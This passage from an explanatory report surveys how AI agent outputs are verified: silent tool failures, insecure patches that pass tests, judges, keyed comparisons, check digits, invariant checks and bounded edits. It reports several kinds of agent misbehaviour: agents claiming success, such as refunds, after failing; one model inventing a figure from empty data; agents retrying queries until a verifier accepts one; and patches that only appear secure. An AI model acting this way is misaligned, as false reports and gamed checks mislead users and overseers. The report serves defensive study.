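The planning benchmark also contained silent errors. Scripts generated its problem texts from formal specifications. In half of the 6,172 texts about robots painting floor tiles, a faulty template put the robot's name where its position should be, as in "The robot is at tile robot1." The same texts reversed every statement about which tile lay next to which. The scripts that wrote and scored the problems ran without reporting an error, and every model scored zero on the 58 faulty problems in the sample. These problems account for 116 of the 187 planning failures in the table. The other 71 wrong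 specifications also ran, so the 100% figure does not depend on the defect.

### Patches that pass their tests

A test supplies the right result for a particular input, which a solver or an interpreter lacks. It doesn't cover other inputs, or properties that its author didn't think to check. Security is often such a property, because code can give every ordinary user the right result and still let an attacker in.

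In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 programming tasks with security requirements to seven agent frameworks, which are programs that organise one or more models into a workflow. Some tasks involved rewriting insecure code to make it secure, and others involved repairing a known weakness in a real project. All the frameworks used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They produced 1,030 usable traces, each a record of one framework's work on one task.

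The first two checks were that the code parsed and that it passed the available functional tests. Code that passed both went to a scanner for known insecure patterns and a scoring rule that looks for user input near dangerous operations. The scanner and scoring rule flagged 252 patches. Manual review confirmed that 170 had a real security weakness, including 39 in which the agent had built a relevant but incomplete defence.

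In one task, the original program inserted text from outside into a command and ran it in the shell, so an attacker could add their own commands. The agent limited the length of the text and renamed some variables but kept the shell call. The tests used harmless inputs and passed.

Bai and colleagues sorted the 170 failures by what the agent had done wrong:

- In 82 cases (48.2%), the agent left out a defence that the task required. The most common form, with 42 cases, was to keep a dangerous function that was already in the code, as in the shell example.
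- In 52 cases (30.6%), it introduced a weakness that had not been there before. Ten of these were passwords or signing keys written directly into the code.
- In 36 cases (21.2%), it added a defence that did not work fully. One agent tried to keep users inside a permitted folder by comparing file paths as plain text, which an attacker can get around.

Missing defences, like payments missing from a list, are hard to catch by running the output because nothing in the remaining code makes a test fail. The incomplete defences had the highest average exploitability score. That score comes from a pattern-matching rule rather than actual attacks, but a visible check could plausibly persuade a reader that the problem is solved.

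Several of the frameworks assign one model to review the code, but that model rarely flagged the weakness. In one case, the planning model left out the requirement that file paths stay inside a safe folder. The programming model followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the code after checking it against the same incomplete plan. Different frameworks also tended to fail in the same way on the same task, so agreement between them would have been little reassurance.

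The 170 cases do not give a failure rate. Bai and colleagues chose later tasks partly to find more examples of rare patterns, which could raise the rate. They also reviewed only the patches their tools had flagged, so they would have missed weaknesses in the others.

### Interfaces that report success

When an agent calls another company's web service, it sees only what the service returns. A success code does not show that the server applied every part of the request, as in the earlier example of the people-search service that ignored a badly written range of company sizes.

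The three searches in that example all used the seniority code `vp`. In a further search, Li and colleagues kept the correct range but replaced `vp` with `vice_president`. The service again reported success, but this time it returned no results. From this call alone, an agent could not determine whether no such people existed or the service didn't recognise the word.

This happens because a validator in front of the server checks the request against the schema. If the schema describes seniority only as "text", any text passes, and the valid codes may be listed only in the documentation or in the server's own program. The server then receives a value it can't interpret. Some servers return an error, but others search for records that match the unknown word and find none, or run the query without the filter.

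SilentProbe distinguishes these cases by comparing the results of three requests: one without the parameter, one with a valid value, and one with the altered value. If the altered value gives the same results as the valid one, the service interpreted it correctly, and if it gives the same results as leaving the parameter out, the service ignored it. An agent that has guessed wrong can't make this comparison because it doesn't have a valid value.

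Li and colleagues recorded 111 explicit errors for machine-readable constraints. The validator in the access layer raised all but one of them, before the request reached the vendor. The result therefore provides evidence about schemas but little about the vendors' own error handling. The validator's messages were also more useful, because they named the faulty parameter and listed its legal values, whereas the 14 rejections from vendors indicated only that the input was invalid.

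Listing the allowed values in the schema can prevent the mistake as well as catch it. One field for a person's department accepted at least eighteen terms, but its description gave only one example. Twelve models tried to fill it in, and all 88 attempts failed silently. After Li and colleagues added the list of terms to the schema, none of 89 attempts failed silently.

Without such a list, the mistake often reached the user. In 41% of the 94 runs that ended with an empty result, the model told the user there was nothing to find, and in 12% it invented a number. One model answered that "5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies", although the service had returned no data. Another removed the filter after two failed searches and received 42,619,384 records unrelated to the department it was asked about.

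### Agents that receive a wrong value

An empty result gives an agent some reason to suspect an error. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) tested what agents do when a tool returns a plausible but wrong value. In its example, a user mostly watches videos about local football, one of which mentions a blockchain token for fans. After a software update, the profile tool labels the user's main interest "blockchain" instead of "local sports". The label is valid, so the next tool accepts it and recommends the wrong products.

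The researchers recorded normal runs of nine workflows from a company's e-commerce systems. At 167 points in these recordings, they prepared three versions of the history: one with the correct value, one with a plausible wrong value, and one with an obvious failure, such as an error message. Ten models then continued from each version with the same tools.

The models completed 72% to 83% of the tasks when the value was correct, 51% to 56% after an obvious failure, and 28% to 40% after a silent error. They did better after obvious failures even though those gave them less information than silent errors did. An agent can at least tell from an error message which step to repeat.

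Agents noticed the silent error and tried to address it in only 21% to 34% of runs, depending on the model. Even in those runs, they succeeded 66% of the time when they called the original tool again and 39% when they did not. One agent recovered the correct timestamps for a live broadcast but then changed its definition of the opening period and picked the wrong comment.

Agents noticed 34% of the numbers that had moved into a neighbouring range, but only 10% of the categories that had become too broad or too narrow. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a wrong category looks odd only to someone who considers the rest of the history. Wrong numbers were also the errors most likely to be harmless. For instance, average viewing times of 64 and 77 seconds led to the same decision because both exceeded the 60-second limit.

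They also told three models to question each tool result before using it. The models noticed more errors and repeated more calls, but they completed few additional tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed none.

These results are optimistic in one respect, because an agent could always get correct data from the recorded tools by repeating the call. A tool with a permanent fault would return the same wrong value again. The researchers also planted every error themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how often such errors occur in real tools. A language model, GLM-5, judged whether each task had succeeded.

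### Agents that report success after failing

An agent can also report that it completed a task when it did not. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this *false success*. For example, a customer-service agent may write that it has processed a $686 refund when the database contains no record of one. The customer has no reason to complain until the money fails to arrive.

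Advani used 9,876 recorded conversations from tau2-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The benchmark compares the database at the end of each conversation with the correct one, so it detects failures regardless of what the agent says. Of the 1,730 failed conversations, 616 (36%) ended with a claim of success and 753 with an admission that the task was unfinished. The other 361 were unclear. Advani classified the final messages by searching for phrases such as "has been processed", and a human reader agreed with 91.5% of the classifications in a sample of 200.

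GPT-5.2 claimed success after 13% of its failures, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so after 79%. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but in that reasoning it tended to argue that the action should have worked rather than check whether it had.

False success also varied by setting, making up 45% of failures for the airline and 47% for the shop, but only 3% for the telephone company. In the airline and shop settings, only the agent can change the records (*single control*). In the telephone setting, the simulated customer can also examine and change things (*dual control*), so a customer whose telephone still doesn't work can contradict the agent. This is a plausible explanation for the difference, but Advani presents it as a hypothesis. Only one of the three domains had dual control, it produced just 15 false successes, and its tasks differed in many ways from those in the other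 two.

A second source was AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps for shopping, music and payments. Some of these agents record "success" or "fail" in a status field when they finish. In the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, agents wrote "success" 75.8% of the time. This figure excludes agents that write "success" every time. It comes from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so it may not describe current models.

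### Why judges miss false success

Companies often monitor agents by having another model read the conversation and judge whether the task is complete. Advani tested five models in this role with several sets of instructions and measured their AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a higher suspicion score to a random false success than to a random real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, 0.64.

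The judges seem to have relied on how confident the agent sounded. They rated conversations with phrases such as "successfully completed" as more complete than conversations in which the agent admitted a problem, even though both had failed. Confident wording can't be the whole explanation, because the score of 0.64 came from a version of the test in which the judge did not see the final message. Giving the same judge the full task specification did not improve the score. The judges apparently failed to compare what the task required with what the tools had done. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be better at this.

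Advani also reports that judges scored no higher than 0.54 on AppWorld, but this is weak evidence against them. The test contained only failed runs, half marked "success" and half marked "fail". A perfect judge would call every run incomplete, so it could not tell the two groups apart and would score 0.5.

Simple statistical detectors did better on the customer-service conversations. They count words and short phrases, giving more weight to those that are rare elsewhere, and learn which combinations tend to accompany false success. They scored about 0.83 on tasks outside the training data. If staff reviewed the 10% of conversations that a detector ranked most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, and half of the conversations they read would be false alarms.

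This 72% is not comparable with the best judge's 13%, although Advani contrasts the two. The published precision and recall imply that about 7% of the detector's test conversations were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, reviewing a tenth of the conversations can find at most about 22% of the false successes. AUROC does not depend on this proportion, and the detector still leads on it, but by a smaller margin (0.83 to 0.64).

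The detector scored 0.95 on AppWorld, but this score has the same weakness as the judges' score. It measures how well the detector distinguishes failed agents that wrote "success" from failed agents that wrote "fail", which anyone can read in the status field.

Since the detector doesn't check the database, it can only learn how false success is usually worded in a particular business. A detector trained on the airline and applied to the shop, or the other way round, scored no more than 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new business, one version rose to between 0.79 and 0.83. When Advani rewrote admissions of failure in a confident style, 20% to 25% of both the detectors' and the judges' verdicts changed. The detector is therefore useful for choosing which conversations a person should read first, but not for determining whether a refund exists.

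### Comparing the final state with the expected one

The surest way to find out whether an agent issued a refund is to check the database. Benchmarks such as tau2-bench start each task from a known database and specify how it should look afterwards. When the agent has finished, a program compares the final database with the expected one and reports any difference. The result doesn't depend on what the agent says it did.

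Comparing the actual state with the expected state catches errors that every earlier stage accepts. In the payment example, the bank would report success for €1,840.00, but the comparison would fail because the expected payment was €1,480.00. The comparison would also catch a missing fortieth payment, because the expected state contains a record that the actual state lacks.

The drawback is that someone must specify the expected state. Someone writing a benchmark invents the task and can work out the right answer in advance. In ordinary use, a customer makes a request in their own words, and nobody has worked out which records should change. A company that already had a reliable list of forty account numbers and amounts could generate the payment instructions with a simple program instead of a model.

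The specification must also be neither too strict nor too loose. If a customer asks for any aisle seat, several final states are correct, and a comparison with only one of them will reject some correct results. A comparison limited to the refunds table will miss a booking the agent deleted by mistake, while one that covers the whole database must ignore harmless differences such as the time of each entry.

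A correct final state does not show that the agent followed the rules. Advani cites a study by Cao and colleagues that examined an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark and found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes. An agent might skip a required identity check and then issue the right refund. Comparing the final state with an expected state can catch this only if the system logs identity checks and the expected state includes them.

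The timing of the comparison also matters, because a comparison made after a bank transfer finds the mistake only once the money has gone. Where possible, the agent can work on a copy of the database, and the system can apply the changes to the real one only if the comparison succeeds.

Partial checks take much less work. If an agent says it has refunded $686, a program can look for a refund of $686 to that customer, using the agent's message as the specification. This would catch the false success in Advani's example, but not an agent that refunds the wrong amount and reports it accurately. A company may know only how many invoices it has, say forty, and their total. Comparing those two numbers with the payments would reveal the missing supplier and the exchanged digits, but not the payment that went to a stranger's account.

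## Checking identifiers and numbers with fixed rules

When a model copies, reformats or edits a document, a program can work out much of the expected output from the input and compare it with the actual output. For example, a company that asks a model for forty payment instructions has usually given it forty invoices, so a program can check the account numbers and amounts against those. This comparison is useful when the model does something a simple program can't, such as rewriting a contract in plain language, and the amounts, dates and names must stay the same.

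### Comparing an output with its source

The comparison takes five steps.

1. *Extract.* A program collects the identifiers, numbers, dates and units from the source and from the output. With each value it stores a *key*, such as an invoice number, which identifies what the value belongs to.
2. *Normalise.* The program rewrites equal values in one standard form, so that "1.480,00 €" and "EUR 1480" both become 1480.00 EUR.
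3. *Apply the permitted changes.* If the task was to convert euros to dollars at a stated rate, the program converts the source values itself. The result is the expected content.
4. *Compare.* The program looks up each key in the expected content and in the output, and compares the two values.
5. *Report.* It lists what is missing, added or changed.

Let $K_E$ be the keys in the expected content and $K_O$ the keys in the output, and let $E(k)$ and $O(k)$ be the values stored under key $k$. The report then consists of three sets:

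$$\text{missing} = K_E \setminus K_O, \qquad \text{added} = K_O \setminus K_E, \qquad \text{changed} = \{k \in K_E \cap K_O : E(k) \neq O(k)\}$$

If all three are empty, the output has preserved everything the program extracted. Anything that the extraction overlooked could still be wrong.

Normalisation should be limited, because the program can't distinguish two strings once it has given them the same standard form. Account numbers should stay as text, since storing them as numbers deletes leading zeros. A normaliser that treats S and 5 as the same character, to allow for scanning errors, would hide the misread booking code in the earlier example. Some values can't be normalised without a convention. For example, 03/04/2026 is 3 April in one country and 4 March in another. *Autonomous ETL Pipelines for Salesforce M&A Consolidation* (2026), a design for merging the customer databases of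 companies that have combined, handles this with a template that specifies each source's date format and time zone. If the program can't interpret a date, it records a problem with that entry and never fills in a default.

The checking program can also lose data. Many programs store keyed values in a structure that holds one value per key, so if an invoice number appears twice, the later row overwrites the earlier one. The program should therefore look for duplicate keys before it compares anything. *Schemas That Hold* (2026) describes a system for loading scientific tables into databases in which no model writes a cell value. After every load, the number of rows read must equal the number loaded plus the number set aside as faulty, or the system undoes the load. Even so, a review of its code found five places where it had once changed data without recording which row.

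### Three faults in a four-row ledger

Suppose a model copies a ledger of four payments and makes three mistakes.

| Invoice | Payee | Source (€) | Output (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 301 | Adler | 1,480.00 | 1,430.00 |
| 302 | Brandt | 925.50 | 2,310.00 |
| 303 | Costa | 2,310.00 | 925.50 |
| 304 | Dumont | 640.00 | (no row) |

It has changed a digit in Adler's amount, swapped the amounts for Brandt and Costa, and dropped Dumont. The next table shows which checks would catch each fault if it were the only one.

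| Check | Information needed from the source | Dropped row | Altered digit | Exchanged amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | None | No | No | No |
| Row count | 4 | Yes | No | No |
| Total | €5,355.50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| List of amounts | The four amounts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keyed comparison | Each amount with its invoice number | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The exchange doesn't change the number of rows, the total or the set of four amounts, so a check that ignores who gets which amount can't detect it.

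With all three faults present, the output's total is €690 too low, which is Dumont's €640 plus the €50 missing from Adler's payment. Nobody could work out that breakdown from the total alone. Errors can also cancel. If one amount were €50 too low and another €50 too high, the total would be right, though the list of amounts would still reveal the mistake.

The keyed comparison reports invoice 304 as missing and the other three as changed, with the old and new amounts. If the model damaged a key, for example by writing invoice 302 as 320, the report would list 302 as missing and 320 as added, and a person would have to recognise these as one mistake. The comparison also covers only the values stored under each invoice. To catch a payment to a stranger's account, the program must store the account number along with the amount.

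Current models sometimes put correct numbers in the wrong place, though rarely when the tables are short. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) compared the results that six models extracted from the tables in ten papers. Excluding one dataset, the models' numbers differed by more than rounding in only 30 of 16,298 pairwise comparisons. These differences involved experimental settings, variants of a method, and the assignment of numbers to rows or columns. The study compared the models with one another, so it would have missed a column heading that all six misread in the same way.

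### Finding keys in running text

Numbers in a paragraph have no row or column to serve as a key. One shortcut is to check only whether each number in the output occurs somewhere in the source, which is the same as the list-of-amounts check.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, measured how often this shortcut fails, using papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments and the agents' result files. Human readers labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of these papers. Of the claims without proper support, about four in five used a number that appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. Searching for the value alone accepted 87% to 95% of these misplaced numbers.

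Their own checker uses the words around a number as a rough key. For a number in a sentence, it takes the nearby words, and for one in a table, the row label, column heading and caption. It then finds every place the value occurs in the result files and counts how many words the claim shares with the file and field names. One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749, and a result file contained 0.87487 in a field called `half_chain_entropy_bits`, so the checker certified the claim. Another paper gave an encoder's result as 0.1000. That value occurred 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting, and the checker did not certify the claim.

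Some matches will occur by chance in a folder with thousands of numbers. The checker therefore repeats the search with up to ten false values close to the real one, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751. In its strict setting, the checker certifies a number only if the real value has a better match than every false one.

Human readers could trace 78 of the 85 claims the check certified (92%) to the right result. But the check certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were also sound. Readers could trace 57% of the uncertified claims in one sample and 72% in another. A missing match is therefore a reason for a person to look at the number, but it is poor evidence that the number is wrong.

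### Check digits and control totals

Check digits let a program test an identifier without consulting a source. Payment card numbers follow the *Luhn rule*. Starting from the right, the program doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The number is valid if the sum is a multiple of 10. In the short number 73585, the 8 doubles to 16 and becomes 7, and the 3 becomes 6. The sum is 5 + 7 + 5 + 6 + 7 = 30, so the number passes.

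A single wrong digit always breaks the rule. The doubling step turns the digits 0 to 9 into 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, all different, so a wrong digit changes the sum by between 1 and 9, too little to reach another multiple of 10. The rule also detects any swap of two neighbouring digits, except 09 for 90 or 90 for 09.

International bank account numbers (IBANs) use a stronger test, the *modulo-97 rule*. Take DE89 3704 0044 0532 0130 00, a common example in documentation. The program moves the first four characters to the end and replaces each letter with a number (A is 10, B is 11, and so on, so D is 13 and E is 14). This gives

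$$370400440532013000131489,$$

which must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 97, and does.

If a digit in a position worth $10^i$ is wrong by $d$, the whole number changes by $d \times 10^i$. Since 97 is prime and divides neither 10 nor any number from 1 to 9, it can't divide this change, so the remainder must change. For example, if the last digit of the account becomes 1, the number grows by $10^6$, which leaves a remainder of 27 when divided by 97. The whole number's remainder is then 28 instead of 1, so the program rejects the IBAN.

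However, the neighbouring account has its own valid IBAN, DE62 3704 0044 0532 0130 01. Its check digits are 62 instead of 89, and this reduction of 27 cancels the 27 that the new last digit added. A model that takes an IBAN from the wrong row of a supplier list copies the check digits with it, so the wrong IBAN passes. The rule also misses some garbled numbers, since about one random number in 97 passes it, and about one in ten passes the Luhn rule.

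*Control totals* protect a whole batch of records in a similar way. Accountants calculate them from the source documents and again from the finished batch. The totals include the number of records, the sum of the amounts and sometimes the sum of the account numbers. This last sum has no meaning in itself, but it would normally change if a payment went to a stranger's account. Exchanging Brandt's and Costa's amounts would not change it.

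A *checksum* is a short value calculated from all the characters of a text in order, so almost any change to the text, including a change in order, produces a different value. Haque and colleagues suggest including a checksum or a test of the list's length in generated code. However, a checksum doesn't show where the change is, and a harmless extra space also changes it. The researchers also suggest keeping the numbers in a separate file and having the model write a program that loads it, so the model doesn't have to copy the numbers.

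### Rounding, units and intended edits

People soon stop reading a report that consists mostly of false alarms, and careless handling of permitted changes produces many of them.

Suppose the task allows the model to round the ledger to whole euros. Brandt's €925.50 becomes €926, and the total becomes €5,356 instead of €5,355.50. A tolerance on the total would prevent a false alarm, but rounding can shift the total by up to 50 cents per row. For forty payments, the tolerance would have to be €20, which could hide a wrong digit worth €20 or less. Having the program round each expected amount first and then compare them exactly is safer.

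The rounding rule can be too loose. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, Solatorio (2025) proposes that a chat application mark a number as verified only if it matches a stored record, which includes what was measured, where, when and in what unit. Each application chooses whether to require exact equality or to permit rounding, abbreviations such as "K" for thousand, or approximations with a word like "about". In one example, the record gives economic growth in the Philippines in 2024 as 5.7%. If the application permits rounding to whole numbers, "6%" passes, as it should. But the published formula rounds both the record and the displayed number before comparing them, so "6.4%" would pass too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues use a better rule, which requires the source value to lie within half a unit of the last digit shown. This rule would accept "6%", because 5.7 is within 0.5 of 6, and reject "6.4%",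 because 5.7 is not within 0.05 of 6.4.

Solatorio's method also relies on the model to link each number to a record. If the model links a sentence about 2024 to the record for 2023 and copies that record correctly, the number still gets its mark even though the sentence is false.

Checks should compare units along with numbers, since changing 1,480 euros to 1,480 dollars alters the amount even though every digit is right. When the task includes a conversion, ordinary code should do the arithmetic. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes a system for collecting published physics results in which a model reads the papers and code converts the units. If no approved conversion exists, the system sends the paper to a person. In a test on 329 papers, the system's fixed checks rejected or downgraded candidate results for 50 of them.

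Suppose the user asks the model to change Adler's payment to €1,580. A plain comparison with the original would flag the change as a mistake if the model made it, and would report nothing if the model forgot. Step 3 avoids both errors by entering €1,580 in the expected content, so the program checks that the model made the requested change and left the rest alone. This works only if someone can state the change precisely. If the request is to correct any mistakes in the ledger, nobody can list the permitted changes in advance, so a person has to read every difference the program finds.

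### Testing whether several answers agree

If an agent queries a database for the number of samples that meet two conditions, the reply may be the only copy of that number it can get, leaving no source to compare it with. A program can still run related queries and check that the results are consistent with each other.

An unchanged total is an example of an *invariant*, a property that must hold before and after a correct transformation. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, apply the term to relations that must hold between the answers of any correct web service. Their system, SilentGuard, runs in the *harness*, the code that carries out an agent's tool calls. Its main invariant concerns counts. If $N$ is the number of records that meet a condition, then for any conditions $A$ and $B$,

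$$N(A \text{ and } B) + N(A \text{ and not } B) = N(A).$$

Suppose a catalogue contains 120 tumour samples, of which 90 passed a quality check and 30 did not. When queried for the samples that passed, those that did not, and all samples, a correct service returns 90, 30 and 120, and the first two counts add up to the third. If the service ignores the quality filter, it returns 120 for all three queries, and the counts no longer add up. The harness sends the extra queries itself and repeats the test for each condition in the agent's request.

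SilentGuard tests several other invariants where the service allows it:

- Every record in a list must meet the conditions, no record may appear twice, and the length of the list must match the reported total.
- Every parameter in a request must be in the service's published list of parameters.
- Changing the value of a filter should change the result, since a service that ignores the filter will return the same count for any value.

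When a count fails the test, the harness repeats the query once. If the new count also fails, the harness removes the number from the reply and tells the agent to try a different query or answer that the count "cannot be determined". It also rejects any final answer that contains an unchecked count. After two rejections, the harness itself answers "cannot be determined".

Dip and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on 36 questions about a catalogue of 400 records. They planted six kinds of fault in the service. With every kind, the service still returned a success code and gave the same result if the agent repeated the request. The first three columns of figures show how the faults affected the answers.

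| What the harness did | Wrong | Correct | "Cannot be determined" | Correct when there was no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warned it and permitted "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the value (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

The warning had little effect, although the agents had evidently noticed it. In a test with an earlier version of the warning, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the problem but still gave the number. Explicit permission to leave the question open helped much more, though between 0% and 59% of answers were still wrong, depending on the model. Without a warning from the check, the same permission had almost no effect, and 73.3% of answers were wrong.

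Newer models also varied in their response to a warning. With the warning, the share of wrong answers fell from 89.4% to 11.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol but rose from 59.0% to 63.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. When SilentGuard withheld the value, no more than 1.4% of either model's answers were wrong.

Hiding the failed count seems to matter in itself. When Dip and colleagues tried a version that accepted only checked counts but left the failed count visible, 8.8% of the open models' answers were wrong. In about half of these cases, the agent had kept changing its query until one passed the test, then reported that query's count, which is the same problem as retrying until a verifier accepts something.

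SilentGuard mostly replaces wrong answers with no answer, but it also withholds some correct ones. Most of those correct answers were probably withheld because of false alarms. One of the six faults made the service ignore the word "not", which spoiled the extra queries but usually left the agent's original count correct. On the faulty runs, withholding answers is still better than doing nothing if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of the benefit from a correct one.

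A check can help the agent fix a request, as well as block an answer, if its error message shows what to change. Dip and colleagues gave the open models documentation for nine real public services with one filter name slightly wrong. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. Comparing the request with the published list of parameters accounted for almost all of this improvement, and did just as well alone. That check blocks a request with the misnamed filter before it leaves the harness, and for several services its error message contains the right name.

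No invariant can catch a service whose wrong answers are consistent with each other. After finishing the design of SilentGuard, Dip and colleagues wrote six new faults and ran 216 queries through the harness without a model. SilentGuard reduced wrong counts from 132 to 53, and all 53 came from faults that kept the equation true, such as a service that matches word stems instead of whole words in every query. They also had the harness repair failed counts by calculating them another way. This returned more correct counts than SilentGuard did (79 against 41), but 49 of the repairs were wrong and labelled as verified by the harness.

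### Bounded edits

Another way to protect a document is to limit which parts the model can change. In a *bounded edit*, the model declares the lines or field it wants to change and supplies only the new content, while a program copies everything else from the original. If the model returns the whole document instead, the program can compare everything outside the declared range with the original, then reject the output and report an error if any character differs.

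*Diffs vs. Whole Files* (2026) describes the usual trade-off in software development. Models that write short edits are less likely to damage code they were not asked to touch, but they produce more edits that the editing program can't apply. These failures are at least visible, unless the program accepts too loose a match and applies the edit anyway.

*Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (Davineni, 2026) tested models on 83 small tasks in configuration files for the server-management system Kubernetes, such as changing how many copies of a program should run. Each model attempted every task five times. When asked to rewrite the whole file, Claude Sonnet 5 made the requested change and no other in 405 of 415 runs. Its ten failures were on six tasks that it completed correctly in other runs. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller model, succeeded in 2.4% of its runs.

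Davineni also asked for a *diff*, a short text that lists the lines to remove and add, with line numbers and a few unchanged lines around them. He captured 415 diffs from Claude Sonnet 5 and applied them with programs of different strictness:

- A strict program, which required everything to match, made the right change with 2.7% of them. Most of the rejected diffs had the wrong line numbers but the right content.
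- A program that ignored the line numbers and looked for a unique match to the quoted lines made the right change with 67.5% and never made a wrong one.
- GNU patch, a standard tool, applied 96.4% in a tolerant setting. In 14.0% of these cases, it changed the wrong place or damaged a neighbouring line, and it gave no error.

These percentages amount to about 344 correct edits and 56 silent errors for the tolerant tool, compared with 280 correct edits and no silent errors for the tool that required a unique match. If a correct edit scores 1 and a rejected edit scores 0, the tolerant tool scores higher only when each silent error subtracts less than about 1.1.

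In Davineni's preferred design, the model names only the resource, the field and the new value. A parser finds the exact characters that hold the old value, and the program replaces only those. If the field doesn't exist, or the program can't determine which of several matches is meant, it rejects the edit. This method was correct in all 415 runs, but Davineni supplied the right field and value, so the result doesn't measure how often a model would choose them correctly. About 80 of the 83 tasks also concerned the same file.

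### PatchWrite and the limits of a compile check

A research paper lacks the named fields of a configuration file, so the range a model may edit has to be a set of lines. *PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) describes an editor for papers written in LaTeX, which a compiler turns into a PDF. The model sees the text with numbered lines and may replace one continuous block of at most 40 lines. The program then checks that the new version compiles and that the compiler's log contains no serious errors, since the compiler often produces a PDF despite them. It also checks that every citation appears in the bibliography, the citation records or the previous version, and that every experimental number appears in the experiment's log. If either check fails, the program restores the last accepted version.

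Yang planted eight kinds of fault in 24 short manuscripts, which gave 192 repair tasks. Each manuscript also contained an unrelated statement that "the encoder uses 12 layers". Yang scripted both of the repairs compared, and wrote a change from 12 to 16 layers into the one that rewrote the whole block. That rewrite changed the statement in all 192 cases, while PatchWrite preserved it in all 192. Every rewritten paper compiled, so a compile check doesn't catch such a change, but the test doesn't measure how often a model would make one.

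In a second test on the same tasks, a real model, Qwen3.7-plus, wrote the edits. PatchWrite accepted 144 of the 192 and rejected the other 48 because in each the model tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the edit format forbids. Yang then told the model to turn unwanted lines into comments, which the compiler ignores, and PatchWrite accepted all 192 edits. But the share of accepted edits that passed a strict test of whether they fixed the fault fell from 93.75% to 84.9%, mainly because commenting out a bad command left its text in the file. PatchWrite accepted 87.5% of the edits from a second model, Kimi K2.6, and 91.1% of those fixed the fault.

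The system can also lose its protection when an edit fails, because the software around PatchWrite then lets the model rewrite the whole section so that the job finishes. Yang, who is affiliated with the company that uses PatchWrite in its product, calls this fallback the real risk in production. A bounded edit protects the rest of the document only if a rejected edit leaves the document unchanged.

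Both checks can miss many errors that use only permitted values. In one task, Qwen had to fix an invented citation and replaced it with a real one from the same paper's bibliography. The paper compiled, but the citation belonged to a sentence about a different claim. Similarly, the number check tests only whether a number appears in the log. If a model swapped an accuracy of 91.4 with the baseline of 68.2, both numbers would still be there, just as the swapped payments were both in the list of amounts. Storing each number in the log under the name of what it measures would allow a keyed comparison.

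A compile check tests even less, because it shows only that the text is valid LaTeX. It can't detect a false sentence, a claim that its source doesn't support, or the deletion of an important qualification. It also can't detect when a correct edit requires another one elsewhere. If a new analysis raises the accuracy in the results section from 91.4 to 92.1 but the abstract is outside the permitted range, the abstract will still give the old figure and the paper will still compile.

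## Checking an edit by reversing it

The comparisons in the last section only work if someone can state what the output should contain, which is difficult when an edit rearranges a whole document. In a *round trip*, the model makes the edit and then undoes it, and a program compares the result with the original. Nobody has to write down what the edited version should look like, because the original serves as the right answer.

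Let $s$ be the original document, $x^{\rightarrow}$ the instruction to make the edit and $x^{\leftarrow}$ the instruction to undo it. If $M(d; x)$ is what the model writes when it receives document $d$ and instruction $x$, then

$$t = M(s; x^{\rightarrow}), \qquad \hat{s} = M(t; x^{\leftarrow}), \qquad \text{score} = \text{sim}(s, \hat{s}).$$

Here $t$ is the edited document, $\hat{s}$ is the reconstruction, and $\text{sim}$ is a function that gives 1 if two documents match in everything it measures and 0 if they have nothing in common. The edit and its reversal take place in separate sessions, so the model has no access to the original while it undoes the edit.

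The idea comes from translation, where people have long checked a text by translating it into another language and back. Hong, Yu and You (2025) applied it to programs as well in *ConsistencyChecker*. In one of their examples, a model replaces a multiplication with a loop of additions and then changes it back. The researchers run the first and last versions on the same inputs and compare the results, so a program can look different and still pass. On translation, their scores had a correlation above 0.7 with a 2024 ranking of the same models, although the round trips used no reference translations.

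### A ledger split into files and merged again

DELEGATE-52, a benchmark by Laban and colleagues, uses round trips on documents from 52 professional fields. One document is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. The first instruction is to split the ledger into one file per expense category, and the second is to merge the files into a single ledger in date order. If the model drops a payment or changes a digit in either step, the merged ledger will normally differ from the original.

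A round trip misses some mistakes, however. Suppose the model puts a train ticket in the file for food but copies the entry correctly. Merging the files by date returns the ticket to its old place, so the score is perfect even though the split was wrong. A good score therefore shows that the content survived the edit, but not that the model carried out the edit properly.

The method also requires edits that can be reversed. No instruction can bring back a deleted paragraph, and a request to make a recipe more appealing has no single opposite. Laban and colleagues make more edits reversible by having the model keep records. If an edit changes the order of sections, for example, the model also writes the old order to a separate file and later uses it to restore the document. They exclude edits that only add material, because the model could undo these by deleting the addition.

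### Scoring meaning instead of characters

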